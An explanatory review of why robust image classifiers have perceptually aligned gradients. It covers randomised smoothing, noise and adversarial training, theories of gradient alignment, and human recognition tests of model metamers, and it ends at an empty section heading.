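Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each training image, so the recognisable reconstructions might be a by-product of that search. Researchers can test this with random noise, which can make a classifier robust without any attack. They either train the network on noisy images, which changes its weights, or average its outputs or gradients over noisy copies of an image, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods are often called randomised smoothing, but they remove different things from the gradient. The best-known images come from a classifier that used both.

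### Averaging removes fine ripples

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, define the averaged classifier as an expectation over Gaussian noise:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from an ordinary network, called the base network. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws $N$ samples of noise and averages over those. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which gives the estimate

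$$\nabla \hat f_\sigma(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

The two-pixel function $f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(100\,x_2)$ shows why averaging can help. The second pixel can never add more than 0.1 to the score. But the gradient with respect to it is $10\cos(100\,x_2)$, which can be as large as 10, while the gradient with respect to the first pixel is always 1. A gradient search would therefore change mainly the second pixel, which barely raises the score.

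Averaging over noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ multiplies the sine term by $e^{-(100 \times 0.05)^2/2}$, or about 0.000004, because the noise spreads the copies over many crests and troughs of the wave. The largest gradient for the second pixel falls from 10 to about 0.00004, while the gradient for the first pixel remains 1. The random shifts used in many gradient searches work the same way, with small displacements instead of noise.

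### Training changes which features count

Suppose instead that a classifier has to separate two classes whose two features are normally distributed. The means are $(1, 0.02)$ for one class and $(-1, -0.02)$ for the other, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.01 for both. The classes differ a lot in the first feature, but images in the same class also vary a lot in it. The difference in the second feature is tiny but very reliable.

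The best classifier adds up the evidence from both features. Its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first class) are linear in the features, and the gradient for a feature with mean $\pm m$ and standard deviation $s$ is $2m/s^2$, which gives $(2, 400)$ for the two features. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but lowering the second feature by 0.04 reduces the log-odds by 16. For a typical member of the first class, they fall from 10 to −6, so the classifier assigns it to the second class.

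Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to both variances, so the best classifier for the noisy data has a gradient of

$$\left(\frac{2}{1 + 0.25},\; \frac{0.04}{0.0001 + 0.25}\right) \approx (1.6,\; 0.16).$$

It now relies on the large, visible difference and barely uses the small one. The same change of 0.04 moves its log-odds by less than 0.01. But its accuracy on clean data is only 84%, because the small difference was more informative.

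Averaging could not have produced this change. The first classifier's log-odds are linear, so positive and negative noise cancel and the averaged log-odds still have a gradient of $(2, 400)$. Cohen and colleagues proved that, when votes are averaged instead, smoothing a linear two-class classifier leaves every label unchanged. Averaging can remove fluctuations that rise and fall within the range of the noise, but the classifier will still rely on a faint feature that steadily shifts the log-odds in one direction.

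### How far the guarantee reaches

Smoothing appeals to people who work on security because it comes with a proof. If the base network gives noisy copies of an image the label $A$ with probability $p_A > \tfrac12$, and there are only two classes, then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

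The proof uses the worst case for the base network. Among all networks that label 90% of the noisy copies $A$, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With 90% of the normally distributed copies on one side, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from their centre, so the attacker has to move the centre that far before half of the copies cross over.

On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example. If the base network cannot recognise images this noisy, the guarantee may apply to a wrong label, so Cohen and colleagues combined smoothing with noise training.

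### Recognisable objects without adversarial training

Kaur and colleagues tested whether smoothed classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients which, when followed, make an image look to people like the target class. Their main classifier was a ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, smoothed with $\sigma = 0.5$. For a starting photograph $x_0$ and a target class $t$, they looked for

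$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x - x_0\| \le 40}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\mathrm{logit}_t(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The search took 300 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 noise samples at each step. The set-up deliberately mirrors Santurkar and colleagues' experiments with adversarially trained networks. The limit of 40 is far larger than any radius that smoothing can guarantee in practice. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$, here 2, with 99.9% confidence would take about 100,000 samples, even if every sample agreed. The guarantee therefore does not explain what the resulting images look like.

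Kaur and colleagues ran the search on a standard network, an adversarially trained one and the smoothed one. The standard network's images looked like grainy versions of the starting photograph. Images from the other two networks took on coherent features of the target class, including when the researchers picked the starting photographs and target classes at random.

They also repeated Santurkar and colleagues' image synthesis with the smoothed classifier. The results resembled the target class but often did not form a coherent scene. For example, one image for "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes.

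Kaur and colleagues concluded that perceptually aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. Their result shows that recognisable images do not require adversarial training, if one accepts their judgement of the pictures. They inspected the pictures only by eye and reported no score or test with independent viewers.

### Scattered features and single objects

With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, the search tended to scatter features of the target class over the image, while with $\sigma = 1.0$ it tended to produce a single, coherent object. Cohen and colleagues trained each base network at the same noise level they used for smoothing, so this comparison does not show whether the training or the averaging caused the difference.

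A likely reason is that stronger noise hides small patterns but not large ones. A classifier can add up evidence over all the pixels a pattern covers. If the pattern covers $n$ pixels with contrast $c$, the evidence grows with $n$ while the accumulated noise grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of evidence to noise is $c\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ rises from 0.25 to 1.0, a pattern of the same contrast must cover 16 times as many pixels to be equally visible. An isolated eye may then be too small to detect, while a whole head is still large enough. Kaur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

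Stronger noise also lowers accuracy. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labelled 67% of clean photographs correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, the noise level that gave the most coherent objects.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the noise level $\sigma$ giving the largest guaranteed radius varied substantially between CIFAR-10 images, and built a system that picks $\sigma$ for each image. Nobody appears to have tried this for image synthesis, where small and large objects might need different amounts of noise.

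### Samples, loss and base network

In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues varied three other settings. The number of noise samples per step had surprisingly little effect. Images made with 20 samples looked much like those made with 75. Images made with a single sample seemed slightly less developed. For example, a terrier had fewer ears.

Maximising the average logit produced more convincing objects than maximising the logarithm of the average probability. This may be partly because a handful of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average logit, meaning that it is right on average, but a biased estimate of the other objective's gradient. The two objectives also differ because the probability of a class can rise when the logits of other classes fall.

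Finally, they compared the noise-trained base network with one trained by SmoothAdv, a method that applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. SmoothAdv gives much higher certified accuracy, yet the two networks' images looked about equally good. If image quality depended on robustness alone, the more robust classifier should have produced noticeably better images.

### Averaging the gradients of an ordinary network

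Kaur and colleagues' standard network had neither noise training nor averaging, and their smoothed one had both. Separating the two effects takes a network with only one of them. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had already averaged the gradients of an ordinary network to get clearer saliency maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

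where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. This is the gradient estimate given above, applied to a network whose training need not have involved noise.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in ordinary saliency maps comes from small, rapid variations in the class score as the input changes. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy that people could not tell from the original, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the label stayed correct throughout. The average gradient over nearby images should then describe the network's behaviour better than the gradient at any single image.

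They tried this on Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values best balanced a sharp map with a recognisable object, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. In 200 randomly chosen photographs, averaged maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients, and improved most where the object stood against a uniform background. The ideal noise level again depended on the image.

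Smilkov and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images, and compared all four combinations of training with or without noise and averaging or not averaging, on Inception and on a small digit classifier. Training with noise made the saliency maps clearer even without averaging, and using both gave the clearest maps. This is the most direct separation of the two operations, but they judged the maps by eye. A saliency map is also an easier test than an inversion, because it can look convincing by highlighting the outline of an object already in the photograph, while a gradient search has to create the object.

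### What training on noise does alone

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the recognisable images are mainly due to training with noise. They point out that Kaur and colleagues' images already look aligned with a single noise sample per step, which leaves nothing to average.

The argument leaves out the averaging that happens during the search. If each of the 300 steps draws fresh noise, the final image reflects 300 samples even when each step uses only one. In the sine wave example, one sample typically gives a gradient of about 7 for the second pixel, compared with 1 for the first. Over 300 equal-sized gradient steps, the contributions for the first pixel add up to 300, while those for the second vary in sign and typically add up to only about 120. The single-sample images are therefore weak evidence against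 averaging. A better test would run the search on the noise-trained network without noise, and on a standard network with averaged gradients.

Pang and colleagues also derived how the training loss changes as noise is added. If $v$ is the variance of the noise and $L$ the average loss on noisy images,

$$\frac{dL}{dv} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_x \log p_v(x \mid y)\big].$$

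The first gradient shows how to change an image to make the classifier more confident of the correct label $y$, and the second shows how to make the image more typical of noisy images of that class. Pang and colleagues take the formula as evidence that noise training gives classifiers some of the properties of image generators. But training lowers the loss, so it tends to make the product smaller, and the formula on its own would push the two gradients in opposite directions, as they acknowledge. For a two-class linear classifier whose log-odds have gradient $w$, the right-hand side reduces to $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,\|w\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This penalty on large gradients fits the fall from 400 to 0.16 in the worked example, but does not by itself explain why the remaining gradient should look like an object.

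Few studies have measured the effect of noise training on gradients or images. One of them, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, included ResNet-18 networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images in its comparison of gradients. The paper calls this method randomised smoothing, but it only adds noise to the images during training and does not average the network over noise when computing gradients, so its results show only the effect of noise training.

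The experiments compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to denoise it. For noise-trained networks, the similarity between the two, measured with LPIPS, peaked at an intermediate noise level and then declined. Adversarial training and penalizing large gradients produced the same pattern.

The two-feature example suggests one reason for the decline. When the added variance is much larger than the variance within the classes, the gradient for each feature becomes proportional to the difference between the class means. For photographs, this would be the difference between two average images, in which most detail has blurred away. Kaur and colleagues instead found that the strongest noise gave the most coherent objects, but they used larger ImageNet photographs, which can withstand more noise, and judged the result of a whole search rather than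 a single gradient. LPIPS is also an imperfect measure here because it compares pictures through the activations of AlexNet, and a gradient displayed as a picture is unlike the photographs on which AlexNet was trained.

### Tests with people

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to recognise images made by inverting classifiers without an image prior. They call these images metamers because each one is equivalent to a photograph for the network, even if not for people. As a control for adversarial training, they trained networks on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. Adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier to recognise, and training on random changes did not have the same effect. This held for ResNet-50 and AlexNet, with 20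 participants in each experiment.

This need not contradict Kaur and colleagues' result, because they used much stronger noise. A random change of length 3, the size that Engstrom and colleagues used in adversarial training, amounts to about 0.008 per pixel value when spread over a whole photograph. The noise in Kaur and colleagues' main experiment was about 65 times as strong. In the two-feature example, noise of 0.008 lowers the gradient only from $(2, 400)$ to about $(2, 244)$, so the classifier still relies mostly on the invisible difference. Feather and colleagues' control shows that small random changes cannot replace adversarial ones of the same size, but it leaves open whether people would recognise metamers from a network trained on much stronger noise.

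The same study also compared VOneAlexNet with LowpassAlexNet. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. LowpassAlexNet has no such noise, but blurs its activations before discarding positions. The two were about equally robust to adversarial examples, yet people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often. Robustness achieved partly through noise therefore doesn't guarantee recognisable images, although the fixed filters may also have contributed to the difference.

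Noise training can make networks more like people in a different respect. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that noise-trained networks predicted how much noise people could tolerate in each image before they failed to recognise the object. Their test used photographs with added noise, so a network could do well on it and still produce unrecognisable images when inverted.

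### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Many recent smoothed classifiers remove the noise before they classify. In this design, called denoised smoothing, the base network is

$$f(x+\varepsilon) = f_{\text{cls}}\big(D(x+\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $D$ is a denoiser and $f_{\text{cls}}$ a classifier that can be an ordinary one. Sun and colleagues use a diffusion model as the denoiser, and describe this approach as having achieved the best certified accuracy for small changes. It would be natural to use such a system for inversion, but the pictures could be misleading about the classifier.

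The gradient passes through the denoiser before it reaches the pixels, and the denoiser has learned from photographs which patterns are plausible. For example, suppose the classifier with gradient $(2, 400)$ has a simple linear denoiser in front of it, designed for features that vary around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the best such denoiser multiplies the first feature by $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and the second by $0.0001/0.2501 \approx 0.0004$. The gradient of the whole system is then about $(1.6, 0.16)$, the same as if the classifier had been trained on noise.

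The gradient correctly describes the combined system, which ignores the faint feature. But the classifier inside it has not changed and would rely on that feature again without the denoiser. If a diffusion model replaced the linear denoiser, the gradient could also reflect how eyes, fur and limbs fit together, which the classifier may never have learned. Learned generators have the same problem, although here what the diffusion model has learned is part of the system under study and not only part of the search.

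The concern follows from how these systems work, and an experiment could show how serious it is. It does not apply to Kaur and colleagues' images, because their classifier had no denoiser. In a system with a denoiser, a researcher could keep the denoiser fixed and change the classifier, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues did when they paired one generator with classifiers trained on cut-up or blurred objects. Structure that appears with every classifier would be weak evidence about any of them.

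## Theories of why robustness makes the images recognisable

Adversarial training and noise training both teach a classifier to label altered images correctly, but neither rewards gradients that look like animals. Kaur and colleagues hoped their results would lead others to explain the link between robustness and recognisable gradients, and several partial explanations now exist. To compare them, it helps to know what gradient a perfect classifier would have.

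### The gradient of a perfect classifier

A perfect classifier would give each label its true probability for the image, $p(y \mid x)$. Bayes' rule relates this to how common the image is within the class, $p(x \mid y)$, and how common it is overall, $p(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The first term on the right points towards images more typical of the class. The classifier's gradient subtracts the second term, which points towards images more typical in general.

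Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and differ in one feature, which is normally distributed with mean 1 for cats, mean −1 for dogs and standard deviation 1 for both. For a typical dog, at −1, the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" is 2 − 0.24 = 1.76, so a search moves towards the cats' mean. For a typical cat, at 1, the first term is 0, but the gradient is still 0.24, so the search continues past the mean. At 3, the first term is −2, which points back towards the mean, but the full gradient is still slightly positive, at 0.005. The search therefore produces an exaggerated cat, which is less typical of cats even though it is more certain to be one.

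If a second feature, such as smoothness, has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of the first, its two terms cancel, so a search that starts from noise will not make the image any smoother. Following the gradient of a perfect classifier could make a photograph of a dog look more like a cat, but it would turn noise into a photograph only to the extent that natural structure helps to tell the classes apart.

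*Your Classifier Can Do More* describes an energy-based reading of classifiers, in which the logit for class $y$ equals $\log p(x, y)$ plus a constant. The logit's gradient would then be $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ alone, and following it would lead to typical members of the class. This would fit Kaur and colleagues' finding that maximising logits gave more convincing objects. But ordinary training doesn't make this reading true, because adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* credits Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) with showing that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. An explanation therefore has to show how robust training constrains the gradient.

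### A penalty on large gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the worst small change to an image raises the loss $\ell$ by approximately

$$\max_{\|d\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(x+d) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the total length of the attacker's change, and the loss rises in proportion to the gradient's length. With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to each pixel separately, and the loss rises in proportion to the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and a limit of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images is therefore, to first order, ordinary training plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x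 \ell\|_q$.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, had derived a related result for random noise. If the noise has a small variance $v$ and the network has outputs $y_k$, training on noisy inputs with a squared-error loss is equivalent to adding

$$\frac{v}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k,i} \Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

For the cross-entropy loss usually used in classification, the result has the same form, but with each term divided by $y_k(1-y_k)$. The derivation also produces terms with second derivatives, which vanish if the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to come close to the best possible outputs.

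The two penalties differ greatly in size. For example, a two-class linear classifier whose log-odds have a gradient of length 1 might label a photograph of 150,528 values correctly with 90% probability. An attack of length 0.5 would then raise the loss by about 0.05. Random noise of the same total length would raise it by less than one ten-millionth on average, because almost all of the noise is at right angles to the gradient. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that training on small random changes did not make metamers recognisable.

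Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the penalty directly by training a Swin transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs while penalising the summed absolute values of the loss gradient. The network classified 51.58% of images correctly under a strong attack, against 56.12% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for a standard one. Its gradients also looked like those of the adversarially trained network. The correlation between gradient strength and the edges in the photograph was −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for both robust ones.

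The equivalence has limits. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty had only 6.82% accuracy under attack with ReLUs, but 30.00% with smooth activation functions. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on a few directions, but reports that adversarial training with multi-step attacks does substantially better when the permitted changes are large.

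A penalty on the gradient's size can explain why the images are recognisable only if it also changes the gradient's direction, because a gradient of pure static is still static after it shrinks a hundredfold. The penalty can change the direction because the classifier still has to separate the classes, and some features separate them with a smaller gradient than others. Among all linear classifiers that produce a given difference in log-odds between two class averages, the smallest gradient is the one that points straight from one average to the other. This is why, in the earlier two-feature example, noise training shifted the weight to the large, visible difference.

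### Directions that lead away from the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* explains the change of direction by assuming that photographs lie on a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of the subject's head, keep it on this surface. Off-manifold changes, such as added static, move it away from the surface at right angles.

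For example, suppose that two neighbouring pixels are equal in every image. Changing both by the same amount keeps an image on the manifold, and changing them by opposite amounts moves it off. If two linear classifiers have gradients $(5, -3)$ and $(1, 1)$, their scores for any image in the data differ only by a fixed constant. But the first gradient is the sum of $(1, 1)$ and an off-manifold part, $(4, -4)$, which makes up 94% of its squared length.

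The paper calls a classifier $f$ relatively robust off the manifold if the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

is small, where $u$ is random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its off-manifold part. As the noise shrinks, this ratio becomes equal to the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length, which is 0.94 in the example. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It shows that robustness in these directions and gradients along the manifold are the same property, but not why training would produce it.

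Under the penalty view, a moderate penalty should mainly remove the off-manifold part of the gradient. The gradient's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its two parts, and the labels in the training data depend only on the part along the manifold. Replacing $(5, -3)$ with $(1, 1)$ cuts the squared length from 34 to 2 without changing any label. Shrinking the remaining part would make the classes harder to separate.

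A second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one given the true probabilities. It divides each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, such as a background that is equally likely with every class. The gradient is a class's own $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ minus the weighted average of these gradients over all classes, by the identity for a perfect classifier. The distractor contributes equally to every class's gradient, so it cancels, and only changes to the signal remain. The proof assumes that the class gradients lie along the manifold. The paper hypothesises, separately from the theorem, that such gradients look meaningful to people.

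For the CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's comparison of gradients, an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, estimated 128 directions along the manifold at each image. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As robust training grew stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily while sensitivity along it hardly changed. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The networks' gradients most resembled a diffusion model's when the networks had become robust off the manifold but were still accurate. Excessively robust networks on small ImageNet images also lost both accuracy and this resemblance.

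In another test, the letter "A" appeared beside each handwritten digit as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one.

These results fit the theory well, but they are correlations, and the paper does not rigorously prove that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) nevertheless treats the theory as the established mechanism. The comparison with a diffusion model is also indirect, because the diffusion model estimates $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ or $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, whereas the gradient of a perfect classifier is the difference between them.

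### Meaningless directions or faint evidence

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, which would not happen if it removed only off-manifold sensitivity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes instead that standard classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see.

The paper's main test altered each training image slightly, so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, and then changed its label to that class. To people, the new labels looked wrong. But a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random. When every image of a class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%, against 10% for guessing. The alterations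 must therefore have contained information that also helps classify unaltered photographs.

The paper also analyses two classes with normally distributed features and proves that, in the worst case, a robust classifier's gradient lies closer to the line between the class averages than the gradient of the best standard classifier does. This is consistent with the theorem about Bayes-optimal classifiers, in which the best classifier already has well-behaved gradients, because the two results use different standards. Normally distributed features vary in every direction, so there is no off-manifold direction to remove, and even a gradient dominated by an invisible difference lies along the data.

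Both accounts may be partly right. The relabelling experiment shows that some of what looks like static in a standard classifier's gradient is real evidence, and the autoencoder experiments suggest that much of the rest is sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs. Images from an adversarially trained classifier also show what a standard classifier uses only where the training removed meaningless sensitivity and not evidence.

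### Gradient alignment as a result of the loss

Pang and colleagues looked for the explanation in the loss. The earlier formula for noise training contains the product of the classifier's gradient and the direction toward more typical class members, and lowering the loss seems to make the two less aligned.

For a perfect classifier, the alignment is positive and equals the average squared length of the gradient. If $g$ is that gradient, then $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = g + \nabla_x \log p(x)$. For any image, $g$ averages to zero over the labels because probabilities sum to 1. Its product with $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ therefore also averages to zero, which leaves an alignment of $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$. In this case the theorem reduces to Bishop's penalty and does not provide a separate reason for gradients to look like objects.

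Their argument for adversarial training uses a new error measure, which compares the classifier's probabilities with the true ones at the worst nearby image. To first order, this equals the ordinary error plus

$$2\epsilon\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x p(y^* \mid x) - \nabla_x p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big\|_q,$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $p_\theta$ the classifier's and $y^*$ the most likely label. The derivation assumes that the classifier gives this label too little probability and every other label too much. Adversarial training lowers an upper bound on the new error, which should bring the classifier's gradient closer to the true one. Past a certain point, it makes the classifier smoother than the true probabilities and the error rises again. This fits the decline in excessively robust networks. However, if the correct label is certain throughout the neighbourhood of an image, the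 true gradient there is zero and the extra term is once more a penalty on the classifier's own gradient. Pang and colleagues do not present their explanations as conclusive.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust classifiers have aligned gradients, one can ask whether classifiers with aligned gradients are robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images with the loss

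$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g_t(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $f_t$ is the logit of class $t$, and $g_t$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine depends only on the gradient's direction, so the loss does not directly penalise the gradient's size. One choice of $g_t$ pointed from the image to the average training image of the class. Another, based on the identity for a perfect classifier, was a diffusion model's estimate of $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ minus its estimate of $\nabla_x \log p(x)$.

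The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One attack could make changes of total length up to 0.5, and the other could change each value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack limited in total length | Attack limited per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned with diffusion gradients | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
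| Adversarial, total length | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per pixel | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Alignment alone thus produced most of the robustness of adversarial training, though it reduced accuracy more. On STL, a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, alignment with diffusion gradients gave 65.96% accuracy under the total-length attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ made the networks more robust and made their gradients look more meaningful.

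Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a simpler target on the full ImageNet, training class gradients to follow the edges in each photograph. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under attack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. But aligning the loss gradient or the saliency map with the edges did not work well, so not every kind of image-like gradient guarantees robustness. The edges are also the same for every class, so a gradient can trace the dog in a photograph without showing how to turn it into a cat.

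These experiments show that alignment can produce robustness, but explaining the recognisable inversions requires showing why robustness produces alignment. Alignment and robustness may go together because both require the classifier to be insensitive to faint or off-manifold changes.

### What the theories leave out

The penalty view explains why gradients can be recognisable without an attack during training, and the off-manifold account offers a reason why they become less recognisable when robustness is too strong. The idea of a signal also fits the failed edit in which a zebra turned into a horse under a blue sky. If horses appear under blue skies more often than zebras do, the sky carries information about the label, and even a perfect classifier would use it.

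None of the theories fully explains inversions that start from noise, because they describe gradients only at or near photographs. Ganz and colleagues observed that alignment trained only at photographs also held for images some distance away, but did not explain why. A full explanation would have to cover all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies this set.

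The theories also concern class scores, while Engstrom and colleagues matched the activations of a whole layer. They succeeded with photographs from outside the nine animal classes. A theory that the classifier ignores whatever does not help separate its classes would not predict this.

The overall level of robustness also does not predict how recognisable the images are, as the comparison of LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet showed. The off-manifold account could explain VOneAlexNet's less recognisable metamers if the ratio of its sensitivity off the manifold to its sensitivity along it were higher than LowpassAlexNet's. Measuring both sensitivities in each network would test the account on a case it was not designed to explain.

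## Whether people recognise what the classifier recognises

A recognisable reconstruction shows that people can recognise one image that produces certain activations. The classifier responds the same way to very many other images, which may look like noise. To test whether people recognise these too, researchers collect many images that a network treats alike and have people, or other networks, classify them.

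### Recognition falls with depth

Feather and colleagues made metamers of photographs by matching a network's activations at one stage at a time. Each search started from white noise and used no image prior, since a prior would have hidden the differences they were looking for. They counted a search as successful only if the metamer's activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random photographs match each other, and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

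Each stage computes its activations from the stage before, so an image that matches at one stage also matches at all later ones. Later stages can therefore add metamers but not remove any. If people recognise the metamers of one stage but not those of a later one, then between those stages the network has lost information that people use to recognise the object.

In the first experiment, 22 people assigned metamers from five standard ImageNet networks to one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages but were close to chance on those from the last stages. The networks classified these late metamers as accurately as the original photographs. People's answers for late metamers showed no reliable pattern, so these images did not suggest a particular wrong object.

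Networks trained on larger datasets or without labels gave similar results. Training on stylised pictures, which makes a network rely less on texture, did not help. Two networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem, and the metamers from their late layers sounded like noise.

Adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than photographs. The scores may also overstate how well people recognised the metamers, since a vague shape can be enough to choose among 16 categories. To test whether smoother images explained the improvement, Feather and colleagues added a total variation penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet. People then recognised more of its metamers, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

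Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, that result is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise late metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and in general they recognised the same sets of metamers as people did. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than a consequence of the task. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes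 some of these peculiarities.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient search does not necessarily sample a network's metamers evenly. The experiments therefore show that unrecognisable metamers exist, but not what share of all metamers they make up. The test can also show that a network differs from people, but not that it recognises what they do, because a network that copied its input would pass perfectly without recognising anything.

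### Matching several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers come from the peculiarities of one network, an image that matches a photograph's activations in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They took ten optimisation steps towards matching the photograph's activations in one network, then ten in the next, and repeated the cycle 4,000 times. They matched activations in layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

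Late metamers from single networks were again unrecognisable, but those from a group of four standard convolutional networks and from a group of three robust ones remained recognisable. Lukas and colleagues report that other networks recognised 42% of late metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments.

Groups of transformers did worse. Metamers from standard transformers looked unnatural and were hard for other networks to recognise. Those from robust transformers looked natural, but other networks still often failed to recognise them. The study did not test people, so it is unclear whether the natural appearance or the networks' failure better predicts whether people would recognise these metamers.

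An image that matches the photograph in all four networks lies in the overlap of their sets of metamers. The search avoids the unrecognisable images in each set, but each network on its own still responds to them as it does to the photograph, so using an ensemble does not make any single network more like people. For each network, the other three act as an image prior made from classifiers instead of photographs.

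### Changing everything except one unit

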